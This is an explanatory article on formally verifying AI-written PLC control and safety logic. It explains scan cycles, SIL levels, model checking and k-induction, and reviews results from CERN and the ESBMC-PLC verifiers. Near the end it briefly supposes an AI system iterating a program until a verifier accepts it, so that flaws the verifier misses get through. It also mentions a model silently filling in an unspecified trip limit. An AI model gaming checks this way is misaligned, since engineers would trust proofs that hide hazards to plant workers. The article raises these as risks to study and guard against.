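# Verifying AI-written control and safety logic before it reaches physical systems

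## Control programs, safety functions and AI-written code

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs such as motors and valves. One PLC can run part of a car assembly line by itself. In a refinery or a waterworks, many PLCs handle local control under a larger control system. The US standards agency NIST describes this arrangement in detail in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Engineers have traditionally written PLC programs by hand, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write them from a description in plain words. Because these programs move machinery, an error in one can injure someone or wreck equipment. Whether the usual checks would find the error before start-up depends a good deal on how PLC programs work.

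### The scan

While it runs, a PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, executes its program, and writes the results to its outputs. Each pass is called a scan. Crouzet's *PLC scan cycle explained*, a manufacturer's guide, gives a rate of hundreds, sometimes thousands, of scans a second. A clock or an event, such as a change in a variable, can start each scan, according to the OPC Foundation's *Introduction to IEC 61131-3*.

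The outputs change only at the end of the pass. If line 10 of a program sets a closed valve to open and line 40 sets it back to closed, the valve never moves, because the controller sends only the last value.

Programs also carry values over from one scan to the next, mostly with function blocks, which are reusable pieces of program that keep their own state. *PLC Program Translation for Verification Purposes* (Darvas, Majzik and Blanco Viñuela, 2017) calls them "stateful functions". Examples include counters and timers, such as a timer that switches its output on once its input has stayed on for five seconds. Such a program may correctly respond differently to the same inputs because its history differs. This makes it harder to test than a function that sorts a list. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tester has to fix a sequence of inputs, the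 starting state and the passage of time, and then decide which scans to look at.

### What the programs look like

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintains the standard for PLC languages, IEC 61131-3. In the current edition, IEC (2025) defines one text language, Structured Text (ST), and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram, along with a notation for laying out step-by-step sequences. ST resembles the teaching language Pascal. These lines start and stop a motor:

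```
IF Stop THEN
    Motor := FALSE;
ELSIF Start THEN
    Motor := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

When nobody presses a button, neither condition holds, and `Motor` keeps its value from the previous scan. When someone presses both buttons at once, stop takes priority because of the order of the conditions. If the branches were swapped, start would take priority instead. The swapped program would still compile, and it would behave exactly like the original in every test where nobody presses both buttons at once.

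A ladder diagram draws the same logic in the form of a relay circuit. Its one rung runs from a power rail on the left to a coil labelled `Motor` on the right. Current can flow through either of two parallel contacts, `Start` or `Motor`, and must then pass through a third contact, which opens when `Stop` is on. The `Motor` contact keeps the motor running after the operator releases the start button.

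Darvas and colleagues show a comparable fragment in ST, ladder, function block diagram and an older assembly-like language, and all four versions give the same results from every starting state. Vendors introduce more variation than the languages do. The standard leaves some details open, and Siemens's versions of the languages depart from it in places, so a program that is right for one make of controller may be wrong for another.

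Researchers have tested language models mostly on ST, but good results in ST may not carry over to the languages engineers must use for some of the most critical logic. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, wrote most of its PLC programs in ST when Darvas and colleagues described its practice, but restrictions kept it from using ST in special cases such as safety systems.

The order of plain assignments matters as well. Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote a program for a shift register, a row of four bits named Q0 to Q3. Each pulse should move every bit one place along and bring a new bit, D0, into Q0. A correct program starts at the far end, copying Q2 into Q3, then Q1 into Q2, and so on, so it reads each old value before overwriting it. GPT-4o started at the near end with `Q0 := D0`. The next line copied the new Q0 into Q1, and the copying continued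 down the row, so D0 reached all four bits in a single scan. A pulse with D0 at 0 should have changed 1111 to 0111, but it gave 0000. The program compiled and ran to the end, and its final outputs were correct because the test sequence reset the register two scans later, so a check of only the last scan would have missed the error.

A related mistake is to call a function block before assigning its inputs for the current scan. The block then uses the previous scan's values, so its output lags. The lag hardly matters for an indicator lamp, but it might for logic that has to catch a brief pulse.

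### Safety functions

Most PLC code is ordinary control code. It keeps a process within normal operating limits by doing things like holding a temperature near its set point or taking a batch through its steps. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes two common forms. A trip acts when a measurement crosses a limit, for instance by cutting the power to an overheating reactor's heater. An interlock blocks a command that could start a hazard, such as starting a saw while its guard is open. HSE adds that a trip should not reset itself unless someone has justified that choice. A one-line request for "a high-pressure trip" would leave out this kind of requirement.

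IEC (2022), in an overview of the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508, gives the example of a pressure vessel: to keep it from rupturing, a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. That is the functional half of the requirement. The other half is how reliably the function must work, and engineers express it as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level covers a tenfold band of risk reduction:

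| Level | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | over 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

Suppose that without protection an accident would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80, which is in the SIL 1 band, would lengthen that interval to about 800 years, though the accident would be just as deadly. For the pressure vessel, IEC calls for a factor of 150, which is in the SIL 2 band.

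The SIL applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, so the program is only one part of what it covers. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can estimate, whereas wrong logic in a program is wrong every time the same conditions recur. IEC classes such failures as systematic, along with faulty specifications and forgotten safety functions, and says that their importance was the reason for having SILs. HSE explains that the standard therefore prescribes working methods for software to match each level.

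Safety logic usually runs on a separate controller, so that a failure in ordinary control does not also disable the protection against it. According to NIST, the two systems were not connected in older plants. Newer designs often let them communicate. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, reported that integrated systems were becoming more widespread, but that few designs yet used a common or combined architecture for control and safety.

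The ordinary control program still affects safety even when it is separate from the safety system. The more often ordinary control fails, the more often the safety system has to step in, and each time it could fail too. HSE therefore wants designers to take the ordinary system's failure rates into account. Unless they treat that system as safety-related, they may not claim that it fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.

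Where several programmable systems guard against the same hazard, HSE asks that they differ enough in technology, manufacturer or software that one mistake does not defeat them all. The same reasoning seems to apply to who writes the code. If one language model writes both the control program and the trip that protects against its failure, a single misreading of the requirements could end up in both. Chen and colleagues warn of this risk when one model writes both a program and its tests, even in separate sessions.

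### Verification and validation

A specification states what a program must do. A program can fail to meet its specification, or the specification itself can be wrong. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed this distinction as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. In verification, engineers ask "am I building the product right?", and in validation they ask "am I building the right product?" For the pressure vessel, verification would establish that the program commands the valve to open in time once the reading reaches 2.6 bar. Validation would determine whether 2.6 bar is the right limit for that vessel, and whether opening that valve is safe in every state of the plant, including during maintenance.

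The motor program above illustrates the difference. A natural property to check is that whenever `Stop` is true, `Motor` is false at the end of the scan, and the program satisfies it. But electricians commonly wire a stop button so that its signal is on while nobody presses it, because a broken wire then has the same effect as pressing the button. With such a button, the program would let the motor run only while somebody held the button down, even though the proof would still be valid. Someone would notice this mistake within a minute of trying the machine, but a similar mistake in a shutdown that acts once in ten years could go unnoticed for a long time.

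The official meanings differ from Boehm's, as Ladkin points out in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* (2017), a book on safety-critical software. Under IEC 61508, validating software means confirming that it satisfies its safety requirements specification, which is closer to what Boehm calls verification. A supplier can therefore call a program "validated" even if nobody has asked whether the specification suits the plant. In the chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, Ladkin also observes that the standards have no term for software that fulfils its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover. Logic that satisfies every property it was checked against but does the wrong thing in the plant can be called "verified-but-wrong logic".

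There is some evidence that specifications are the larger problem. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of them primarily to specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 20% to changes after commissioning. Even flawless coding would not have prevented most of these incidents. However, the sample is small and comes from plants where people wrote the code, so the proportions could be quite different for AI-written programs.

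### From specification to commissioning

On a typical project, the team first works out what can go wrong and writes the specification. A programmer turns it into code, which a colleague reviews. The team then runs the program against a simulation of the plant, the physical equipment and process that the controller acts on. For the factory test, the supplier sets up the actual controller in a workshop, feeds it artificial signals and shows the customer how it responds. Commissioning comes last, when engineers connect the controller to the real sensors and valves on site and start the equipment in stages. The team can use formal methods such as model checking once there is code to check, before any equipment moves. Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a program model for one that breaks a stated property.

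Finding errors early on this route matters because many plants run continuously, and NIST notes that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Restarting a controller to try to fix a problem, as people usually do with office computers, is rarely acceptable.

The language model is used for the coding step. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, it receives a description of the required behaviour, the names, types and starting values of the inputs and outputs, and constants such as delays, and it returns a complete ST program. Companies increasingly propose AI assistants for this work, but Mező and Jacsó (2026) judge in *Recent Advances in PLC Programming Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* that actual use is at an early stage, with exploratory research and cautious adoption.

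Models can also help draft requirements from existing programs and can write test inputs. Chen and colleagues used them for both, then had two PLC engineers review the results. Without such a review, agreement between an AI-written program and an AI-written specification is weaker evidence of correctness, because both may contain the same misunderstanding.

The coding step produces a fixed text, which separates AI-written control logic from AI that controls equipment live and raises other problems. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with seven other agencies. The guidance notes that some modern PLCs already run small predictive models, and that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different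 responses. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants.

An ST program written by a language model has none of that randomness. The model may produce a different program if asked again, but the saved program stays the same until somebody changes it, and engineers can read it, simulate it and try to prove properties of it before it controls anything. The agencies' warning does not obviously extend to drafting code under those conditions. Drafting can still involve safety decisions, though. If the specification omits a trip limit and the model fills one in, that value stays in the program until a person notices it.

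Being able to inspect a program is useful only if inspection reveals its errors. How good is the code that language models write for these controllers, and which of its errors does formal checking catch? What specifications does the checking require, and who can write them? Who is liable when logic that passed its checks causes an injury?

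## What a formal proof about a control program establishes

A test runs a control program on a few chosen input sequences. Model checking, in its strongest forms, covers all possible sequences. When it finds no violation, the result is a proof that holds for any button presses and sensor readings, however long the controller runs. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the program, so its value to an engineer depends on how closely that model matches the controller.

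A small program that controls a valve for filling a tank is enough to show the whole method. `Start` is true while an operator presses the start button, `HighLevel` is true when the tank is full, and `EStop` is true when someone has hit the emergency stop. `Valve` is true when the valve should be open.

```
IF HighLevel OR EStop THEN
    Valve := FALSE;
END_IF;
IF Start THEN
    Valve := TRUE;
END_IF;
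```

### From program to transition system

A transition system consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and a rule for which states can follow which. For a PLC program it is natural to treat one scan as one step. The state is then whatever the controller remembers between scans, which here is the single bit `Valve`. Write V for that bit before the scan, V′ for the same bit afterwards, and S, H and E for the three inputs. The program amounts to this rule, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

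```
V′ = S ∨ (V ∧ ¬H ∧ ¬E)
```

The valve is open after the scan if someone is pressing start, or if it was open before and neither stop condition holds.

Tools derive such rules mechanically. *Applying model checking to industrial-sized PLC programs* (Fernández Adiego, Darvas and colleagues, 2015) describes the translation that CERN uses. Each statement becomes a location in a graph, and arrows between locations carry conditions and assignments. An assignment has one arrow, which updates one variable. An `IF` has two arrows, one for when the condition is true and one for when it is false. A `WHILE` loop works the same way, with a path back to its start.

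In the model, each input can take any value at the start of each scan, so a proof holds for every sequence of inputs from the plant. The model contains no tank, so the level may be high in one scan, low in the next and high again in the third. As a result, a tool will sometimes report a violation that no real tank could cause.

### Stating the property

The valve must be closed at the end of any scan in which the tank is full or someone has hit the emergency stop. Temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, expresses this as:

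```
AG ( (end ∧ (H ∨ E)) → ¬V )
```

`A` means "on every possible run" and `G` means "at every moment". The marker `end` is true only when a scan has finished. Without it, the checker would also report errors for temporary values that `Valve` holds mid-scan and that never reach the physical valve.

Most control engineers do not write temporal logic. In *Practice-Oriented Formal Methods to Support the Software Development of Industrial Control Systems*, Darvas (2017) names usability and performance as the two main obstacles to formal methods in this field. CERN's tool PLCverif lets engineers state requirements without writing the notation. They pick a ready-made sentence with gaps and fill them with expressions from the program, as Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez explain in the 2021 conference paper *PLCverif*. One sentence requires that whenever a first expression is true at the end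 of a cycle, a second must also be true at that point. Here the engineer would enter `HighLevel OR EStop` and `NOT Valve`, and the tool would supply the formula.

Other properties need other forms. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents a verifier that reads ladder diagrams and offers five kinds of property. Mutual exclusion means that at most one of several outputs is on, and a response property means that an output follows its trigger within a set number of scans. Reachability means that something, such as the valve opening, is possible. Checking it catches a program consisting only of `Valve := FALSE;`, which satisfies the safety property above in every scan but never opens the valve.

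### Searching for a violation

Three inputs give eight combinations, and the valve may be open or closed when the scan begins, so there are 16 cases per scan. The table groups them and compares the program above with a version with its two `IF` statements swapped.

| `Start` | `HighLevel`, `EStop` | Cases | Valve after the scan, program as written | Valve after the scan, statements swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
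| off | both off | 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| on | both off | 2 | open | open |
| off | at least one on | 6 | closed | closed |
| on | at least one on | 6 | open (violation) | closed |

The property fails in six cases. A model checker would return one of them as a counterexample, such as the case where the valve is closed, the tank is full, and the operator presses start. The first statement closes the valve, the second opens it, and the scan ends with liquid running into a full tank. A tester who tries the three inputs one at a time would miss this failure, because the two versions behave identically in the other ten cases.

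After the swap, the rule becomes:

```
V′ = (V ∨ S) ∧ ¬(H ∨ E)
```

All 16 cases now pass. The formula also shows why without any counting: if H or E is true, the right-hand side is false.

Explicit-state model checking goes through cases one by one. The tool starts from the initial state, computes every state that can follow it, and continues until it finds no new ones. Symbolic model checking works on whole sets of states, represented by formulas. The formula "V is false" stands for half of all states, however many other variables there are. The model checker NuSMV can store such formulas as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams. It begins with the set of initial states, adds every state reachable in one more scan, and stops when the set no longer grows. For the fill valve, the set starts as {closed}, grows to {closed, open}, and then stays the same. If no state in the final set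 breaks the property, the property holds after any number of scans.

Bounded model checking asks a narrower question, whether a violation can occur within the first k scans. The tool writes out k copies of the scan rule, one after another, and joins them into a single formula:

```
I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, x₁, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, xₖ, sₖ) ∧ (¬P₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Pₖ)
```

In this formula, I describes the starting state, T is the scan rule, x₁ to xₖ are the inputs, and Pᵢ means that the property holds at the end of scan i. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they give a counterexample scan by scan. If none exist, the property holds for the first k scans, but the result does not cover scan k + 1. A PLC runs its loop for years, so a bounded search, though good at finding errors, cannot by itself establish that a property always holds.

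The time needed to check additional scans varies a great deal. In a test by Dantas and colleagues, bounded checking took 32 seconds to show that no run of up to 201 scans broke a two-second deadline when every scan lasted exactly 10 milliseconds. When scans could last anywhere from 10 to 30 milliseconds, the tool had reached only nine scans after 300 seconds.

k-induction closes the gap with a second step. As well as checking the first k scans, the tool asks whether k consecutive scans that satisfy the property, starting from any state at all, could lead to one that breaks it. If they cannot, the property holds forever. The swapped fill-valve program passes with k = 1.

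"Any state at all" includes states the program can never reach. Suppose two counters count the same pulses up to eight, and the property is that their outputs always agree. The counts are always equal in the real program, but the induction step may start with one at five and the other at seven. Both outputs are off, so they agree until the next pulse takes the counts to six and eight and only the second output turns on. No value of k rules this out, because the outputs can agree for any number of steps before that pulse arrives. Someone has to supply the extra fact that the counts are equal, or use a method that computes the reachable states. When Dantas and colleagues tried a family of such programs, their own tool could not settle the correct ones, while PLCverif with NuSMV proved them all.

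An inconclusive result, in which the verifier neither proves nor refutes the property, can come from the way a tool represents the program as much as from the program itself. ESBMC-PLC proved 127 benchmark programs safe. The same solver proved only two of them when it used C code generated by MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler. MATIEC attaches a flag to each variable so that an engineer can override its value. The programs never set this flag, but the induction step could start from a state in which it was set. After Dantas and colleagues added the fact that no variable was overridden, along with a similar fact for counters, the solver completed most of the missing proofs.

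Both k-induction and bounded checking need a solver for their formulas. A SAT solver handles formulas made of true-or-false variables. An SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories) also handles numbers, so a condition such as `Level > 900` can stay in the formula as an arithmetic constraint. SMT solvers can also treat a number as a fixed-length string of bits, so they can model how a 16-bit integer on a controller typically wraps round to a negative value when it passes 32,767.

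### State explosion

Suppose the fill-valve program also reads a 16-bit integer, which has 65,536 possible values. The number of cases per scan then rises from 16 to 1,048,576. A computer can still list a million cases quickly, but a second integer raises the number to about 69 billion, and a third to about 4.5 quadrillion. This growth is called state explosion, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that numeric variables are one of its main sources in CERN's programs.

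Symbolic methods and SMT solvers help, but Fernández Adiego and colleagues had to shrink their models of real programs before the available tools could verify them. One reduction, called cone of influence, deletes every variable that cannot affect the property. If the fill-valve program only shows the new integer on a display, this removes the integer and leaves 16 cases. Another reduction fixes configuration settings at the values the plant uses.

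The integer does matter if the program computes `HighLevel` itself by testing whether `Level` exceeds 900. Variable abstraction replaces the result of that test with a bit that may be true or false in any scan. `Level` then has no influence and can be removed from the model. The swapped program still passes, and because the looser model includes every behaviour of the real program, the proof holds for it too.

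A violation found in the abstract model may be impossible in the real program. For example, a program might open a drain valve when `Level` is above 900 and a fill valve when it is below 100, and the property to check is that the two are never open together. If the abstraction replaces each comparison with a free bit, both bits can be true at once, and the checker reports a violation that no value of `Level` could cause. The tool or the engineer must then examine the counterexample and, if it is spurious, restore some of the detail. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this cycle.

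CERN has used such reductions to check programs from working installations, and has found errors in them. Some programs remain too large to check even after reduction. Verifying a program's modules separately and combining the results could help, but as of 2021 Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had found no general way to do this for PLC projects.

### What has to be true besides the proof

The proof for the swapped fill-valve program concerns four bits and one formula. Whether the real valve stays shut when the tank is full also depends on conditions outside the proof.

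Satisfying the property prevents an overflow only if the sensor and valve work. `HighLevel` is the sensor's signal, not the level itself. If the float switch sticks and the signal stays off, the program keeps the valve open and the tank overflows without violating the property. The same can happen if the valve jams open after the controller commands it to close.

The controller also takes time to respond. If the level goes high just after the controller has read its inputs, it won't register the change until the next scan. With 10-millisecond scans, the output can lag by almost 20 milliseconds, plus the time the valve takes to move. That delay hardly matters for a tank, though it might for a press.

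Programs with timers depend on the clock more directly. Dantas and colleagues proved that a 50-millisecond timer would respond within 50 milliseconds in a program with 10-millisecond scans. When they ran MATIEC's timer code with one scan that lasted 40 milliseconds, the response took 80 milliseconds. The proof was valid, but it assumed that no scan overruns. They also found that OpenPLC, a widely used open-source controller platform, adds the planned scan length to its clock after every scan, however long the scan took. Its timers must therefore run slow when scans overrun.

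A further assumption concerns interrupts, which let a PLC break off its main program to handle an urgent event. Fernández Adiego and colleagues model interrupt routines as if they ran at the end of the cycle, which is accurate only if the interrupting code and the interrupted code share no variables. They regard this assumption as reasonable for PLC programs, and existing analysis tools can check whether it holds.

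The controller also runs code that the engineer never sees. Manufacturers build instructions into the firmware for jobs such as moving an axis, copying memory or opening a network connection. A verifier typically models an instruction by what it should do. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues tested what such instructions actually do in *An LLM-Driven Fuzzing Framework for Detecting Logic Instruction Bugs in PLCs*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They had a language model write small test programs that call the instructions in unusual orders, ran the programs on physical controllers with unusual values, and watched the logs, status lights and network connections for signs of failure.

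A deliberate search for odd combinations found 19 bugs, four of them previously unknown, in six production PLCs from three manufacturers. Several could force the controller to shut down. On a Rockwell ControlLogix 5570, a stop command could interrupt an unfinished motion command and corrupt its memory. The controller crashed and the axis halted short of its target. A proof that the program issues the stop command at the right moment would still be correct, but it would not prevent this crash. Because the search targeted odd combinations, the bug count gives no failure rate for ordinary programs.

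Finally, PLCverif and ESBMC-PLC check the program that the engineer wrote, but the controller runs the compiled version. A compiler bug can make a correct program behave incorrectly, and a bug in the verifier's translation can make its proof apply to a different program from the one the engineer wrote. Detecting either error requires an independent account of what the program means.

### How researchers test the translation

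The IEC standard does not fully provide that account. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-ST* that it leaves the remainder of a negative number undefined. When they computed `-7 MOD 3`, the commercial system CODESYS gave −1 and the version of OpenPLC they tested gave 2. A program might use such a remainder to choose among pumps 0, 1 and 2. A verifier that assumes OpenPLC's behavior could prove that some pump always runs, but the proof would not hold on a CODESYS controller, where the program could ask for pump −1.

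K-ST is a complete set of rules for what the main features of ST do, written in K, a framework for defining programming languages. K can execute these rules, so Wang and colleagues ran ST programs on them and compared the results with those of commercial compilers. K-ST could run 509 of the 567 programs they collected from GitHub, and its results matched the compilers' for all 509. The other 58 relied on functions specific to a vendor or to hardware. Because the commercial compilers are closed, the researchers had to paste in the programs by hand, sometimes after adapting them.

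They also used K-ST to test OpenPLC's compiler, and found five bugs and nine missing or defective features. One bug made the remainder after division by zero come out as 0, with no error. All the GitHub programs that ran on both systems gave the same results on each. Differences appeared only among the more than 30,000 variants made by randomly altering 30 of the programs. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary code, at least for this one compiler, but less so about code that does something unusual.

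Researchers have applied the same idea to a verifier. K-ST did not cover ladder diagrams, so in July 2026 Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior wrote executable rules for them in *K-ESBMC*. They first compared their timers and counters, scan by scan, with the code that OpenPLC runs, and found mistakes in their own rules, including timers that fired one scan early. They then ran 13 benchmark programs through both the new rules and an earlier version of ESBMC-PLC, their own verifier.

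The two agreed on ten. All three disagreements involved timers, and the verifier was wrong each time. One program controlled a stairwell light that stays on for a while after a motion sensor detects someone. The benchmark's property allowed the light to be on only while the sensor or a button state was active, so the delay violated it. The verifier printed a warning that it did not yet model the timer, left the timer out, and reported success. The property was a poor one, since a stairwell light is supposed to stay on, but the verifier should still have reported the violation. The other two disagreements came from versions of a traffic-light controller. The verifier let the timer outputs take any value, and it reported a conflict between green lights that could happen only if all four phases were active at once.

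Ordinary use probably would not have revealed such faults reliably. Dantas and colleagues made 60 small changes, each imitating a translation error, to two of the benchmark programs. Forty altered what the program did, but only 11 of those 40 changed whether it satisfied its safety properties. A translator could therefore be wrong in many ways and still return the expected verdict on its benchmarks.

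By October 2026 the team had listed 17 defects found while developing the translator. Six could have led the translator to prove a false property, and the team has since fixed each one or made the translator reject the affected programs. One of the other defects made it treat 16-bit integers as 32-bit, so numbers in the model did not wrap where they would on the controller. Comparison with other tools exposed some of the 17 and reading the code exposed others, but no single technique found most of them.

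The October version also checks the translation of each program separately. It combines one scan of its own model and one scan of MATIEC's C code in a single SMT query to check whether any inputs and stored values could make the results differ. On the benchmark suite, Dantas and colleagues found 210 of 229 programs equivalent. Thirteen differed, all because the translator ignored an input that switches certain function blocks off, and the remaining six could not be compared. They repeated the check on 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects. The tool accepted only 115, because the rest used unsupported features, and all 104 that it could compare matched. These programs were small, typically with about six elements, and came mostly from teaching or hobby projects.

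In a separate check, PLCverif with NuSMV, which shares neither translator nor solver with ESBMC-PLC, reached the same verdict as ESBMC-PLC on all 207 benchmark programs that the researchers could run through both. This makes a gross error in either tool unlikely for programs of that kind. The evidence is weaker for programs running on a commercial controller. The query that compares the translator with MATIEC covers only one scan, with timers and counters at their starting values, and would miss an error common to both. Dantas and colleagues name a commercial controller as a possible reference for future work.

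### Does it matter who wrote the code?

The proof is the same whether an engineer or a language model wrote the program, because the rule for the fill valve and the 16 cases don't change. Much of the usual confidence in software does depend on who wrote it. A reviewer may trust a colleague with a long record on similar plants, and safety standards prescribe how a team should work. A language model offers little basis for that kind of confidence, so evidence that doesn't depend on the author is attractive.

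A program's author can still affect whether a proof can be obtained. Verifiers more often reject or time out on code with many unsupported instructions or awkward arithmetic, and timers have caused problems in experiments with AI-written programs. If the same model wrote both the program and the property, it may also affect what the property leaves out.

Authorship matters more for the verifier, because one fault in a translator can invalidate every proof that depends on it. Dantas and colleagues disclose that they used Anthropic's Claude to write and review parts of the code and test programs for the verifier ESBMC-PLC, and that they then reviewed and tested all of that work themselves.

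A subtler risk arises when an AI system keeps rewriting a program until the verifier accepts it. Each proof is as valid as it would be for a program written once, but the process discards only the faulty versions that the verifier can detect. With the July translator, a program whose only fault depended on a skipped timer would have passed, and the more versions a model tries, the more likely it is to produce such a program. Engineers could reduce this risk by checking the final program with a second verifier that has its own translator and has given the model no feedback.

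## What formal verification has found in industrial control programs

The case for using formal methods on AI-written control logic rests largely on what these methods have found in human-written programs. Much of the detailed evidence comes from CERN, whose engineers develop the verifier PLCverif and use it on the PLCs that control the laboratory's accelerators, cooling and gas systems. The table covers four of these PLC programs. Fernández Adiego and colleagues reported on the first two in 2015, and *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2022) reported on the other two.

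| Program | Size | Properties | Outcome | Computer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library block for valves, heaters and motors | 600 lines | 52 | 11 failed | 6 seconds for one property |
| Liquid-nitrogen storage | 17,500 lines | about 30 | all proved | under a minute for one property |
| Accelerator access: door monitoring | about 700 lines | 16 | all proved | 41 seconds for all 16 |
| Accelerator access: switching between beam and access | about 1,200 lines | several | errors in both program and specification | 93 and 147 seconds for two of them |

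### Errors that testing had missed

The library block in the first row, called OnOff, drives any device that is either on or off. It has 60 inputs, 62 outputs and several operating modes. Many CERN installations already used it, and Fernández Adiego and colleagues describe it as well tested. Its developers supplied 52 requirements, and the block failed 11 of them. The developers had to change the program in four of those cases, and in the other seven the requirement was incomplete or wrong.

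One of the failed requirements was that the output should keep its value if someone is operating the device locally, no interlock is active and nobody has made a valid request for a change. A developer expressed this with one of PLCverif's ready-made sentences, which covers two consecutive scans. The block had about 10²¹⁸ potential states before reduction and about 4 × 10²⁶ afterwards. The model checker took 6 seconds to find that the requirement failed, or 19 seconds when it also produced a counterexample.

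A fault in the translation could have caused a false alarm, so the team turned the counterexample into a small PLC program that fed the same inputs to the real block on real hardware. The block misbehaved there too. Engineers can confirm a reported error this way, but they have no equally simple way to confirm a proof.

Darvas and colleagues, in a 2015 paper on PLCverif, show how small such an error can be. Their example comes from a CERN library block of about 600 lines. After an interlock has stopped a device, the operator is supposed to acknowledge the interlock before restarting. With shortened names, the program decided whether to allow a restart like this:

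```
IF (Restart AND NOT Interlock) OR
   (AllowedDuringInterlock AND Restart AND Interlock)
   AND NOT NotAcknowledged THEN
    RestartAllowed := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

ST evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so the third line restricts only the second line. If the interlock comes on in one scan and clears in the next, an operator who then presses restart gets permission without acknowledging anything. Parentheses around the first two lines fix this.

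The checker found the fault in the excerpt in less than a second. It also found the fault in the full program, which has around 200 variables. Nobody had known it was there. A tester could have found it with a two-scan test, but only by thinking of that particular order of events.

### Larger programs

The nitrogen program controls part of the cooling system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Its model started with 31,402 variables. Deleting those that could not affect the property left 3,757, which was still too many to verify. Four rounds of abstraction reduced this to 32, and the proof then took 4.5 seconds.

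All of the roughly 30 requirements held, but most were simple. A typical one was that the program must request that the heater switch off when a tank's control sequence is in its stop step. To keep the model manageable, the team relied on the specifications of the library blocks instead of their code, and checked the blocks separately. The proofs therefore cover how the application connects its blocks. They hold for the running plant only if each block meets its specification, and the OnOff block did not always do so when the team first checked it.

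The two access-control functions protect people at the Super Proton Synchrotron, another CERN accelerator. The system keeps people out while the beam is on, and stops the beam if it detects a hazard such as an open door. The accelerator has 16 access zones, each with its own PLC. All 16 PLCs run the same program, with settings that describe the doors and emergency handles in each PLC's zone. CERN adds and modifies zones, so the program has to be correct for future settings too.

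The function that monitors the doors has about 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations of settings and inputs, too many to test individually, but PLCverif proved the function's 16 properties in 41 seconds. The number of combinations poorly predicts how hard a program is for a symbolic checker, which can quickly process a large program with regular logic but get stuck on a smaller one with awkward arithmetic.

The system's designers had written 106 formulas covering 29 program blocks, which gave the verification team an unusually precise starting point. Even so, the team found several mismatches in the function that decides when the accelerator may switch between beam and access. In one, the documented formula for switching to beam lacked a variable. In another, the program lacked some of the conditions for releasing an access key, and the developers corrected it before commissioning. CERN's access-control experts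 were also testing the system in a laboratory, and it is unclear whether their tests would have caught these two errors.

Fernández and colleagues validated only a few of the critical functions. Some of the others had too many settings and inputs for the checker to finish. The published successes therefore partly reflect which programs the tool could handle.

### Verifying another organisation's program

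CERN checked its own programs in all of these projects. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first time one organisation trusted another to verify a complete safety-critical PLC project. The program keeps people out of areas exposed to radiation at FAIR, an accelerator facility at the GSI research centre in Darmstadt, Germany.

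GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and a separate CERN team verified it. When a check failed, the verifiers told GSI, whose engineers worked with the developers to work out whether the program or the requirement was wrong. The teams repeated this until the verifiers found no more discrepancies between the program and the formal requirements. The process also gave GSI a clearer statement of what it wanted.

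The hardest parts to model were the ready-made Siemens functions that the program used, because the manufacturer hides their code. One of them, FDBACK, raises an error if a device's feedback signal does not follow its command within a set time. The verifiers studied the manual, ran the function in a simulator and recorded how its outputs changed from scan to scan. They then wrote a replacement of about 100 lines and used PLCverif to check that it reproduced every recorded scenario.

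The proof of the whole program relies on the assumption that the hidden function also behaves like the replacement in situations that nobody simulated. A proof of an AI-written program that calls such functions would need the same assumption. PLCverif now includes the replacements, so later projects can reuse them.

Engineers in other safety-critical fields have also used model checking. A railway interlocking prevents signals and points from setting up conflicting train movements. Fernández and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Pavlovic and Ehrich translated an interlocking program from function block diagrams into input for the model checker NuSMV. Fernández and colleagues also cite a formal verification of the program that opens and closes train doors on the Brasília metro. In Finland, Pakonen and colleagues reported in 2017 on practical uses of model checking in the nuclear industry,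 and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list that group's tool, MODCHK, among the alternatives to PLCverif.

### Tools for ladder diagrams

PLCverif was built around the Siemens text languages and does not read ladder diagrams. Dantas and colleagues, in a June 2026 paper on their tool ESBMC-PLC+, cite an estimate that ladder accounts for more than 60% of installed programs in North American and Japanese manufacturing. To check one of those programs with PLCverif, an engineer would first have to translate it, which could introduce or remove errors.

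The ESBMC-PLC tools read ladder diagrams directly. The first version correctly handled only diagrams encoded as text. It also accepted the graphical files that most editors export, but built an empty model in which every output stayed off, so almost any safety property held. ESBMC-GraphPLC fixed this for simple diagrams. ESBMC-PLC+ added timers, counters and a way to check ST programs.

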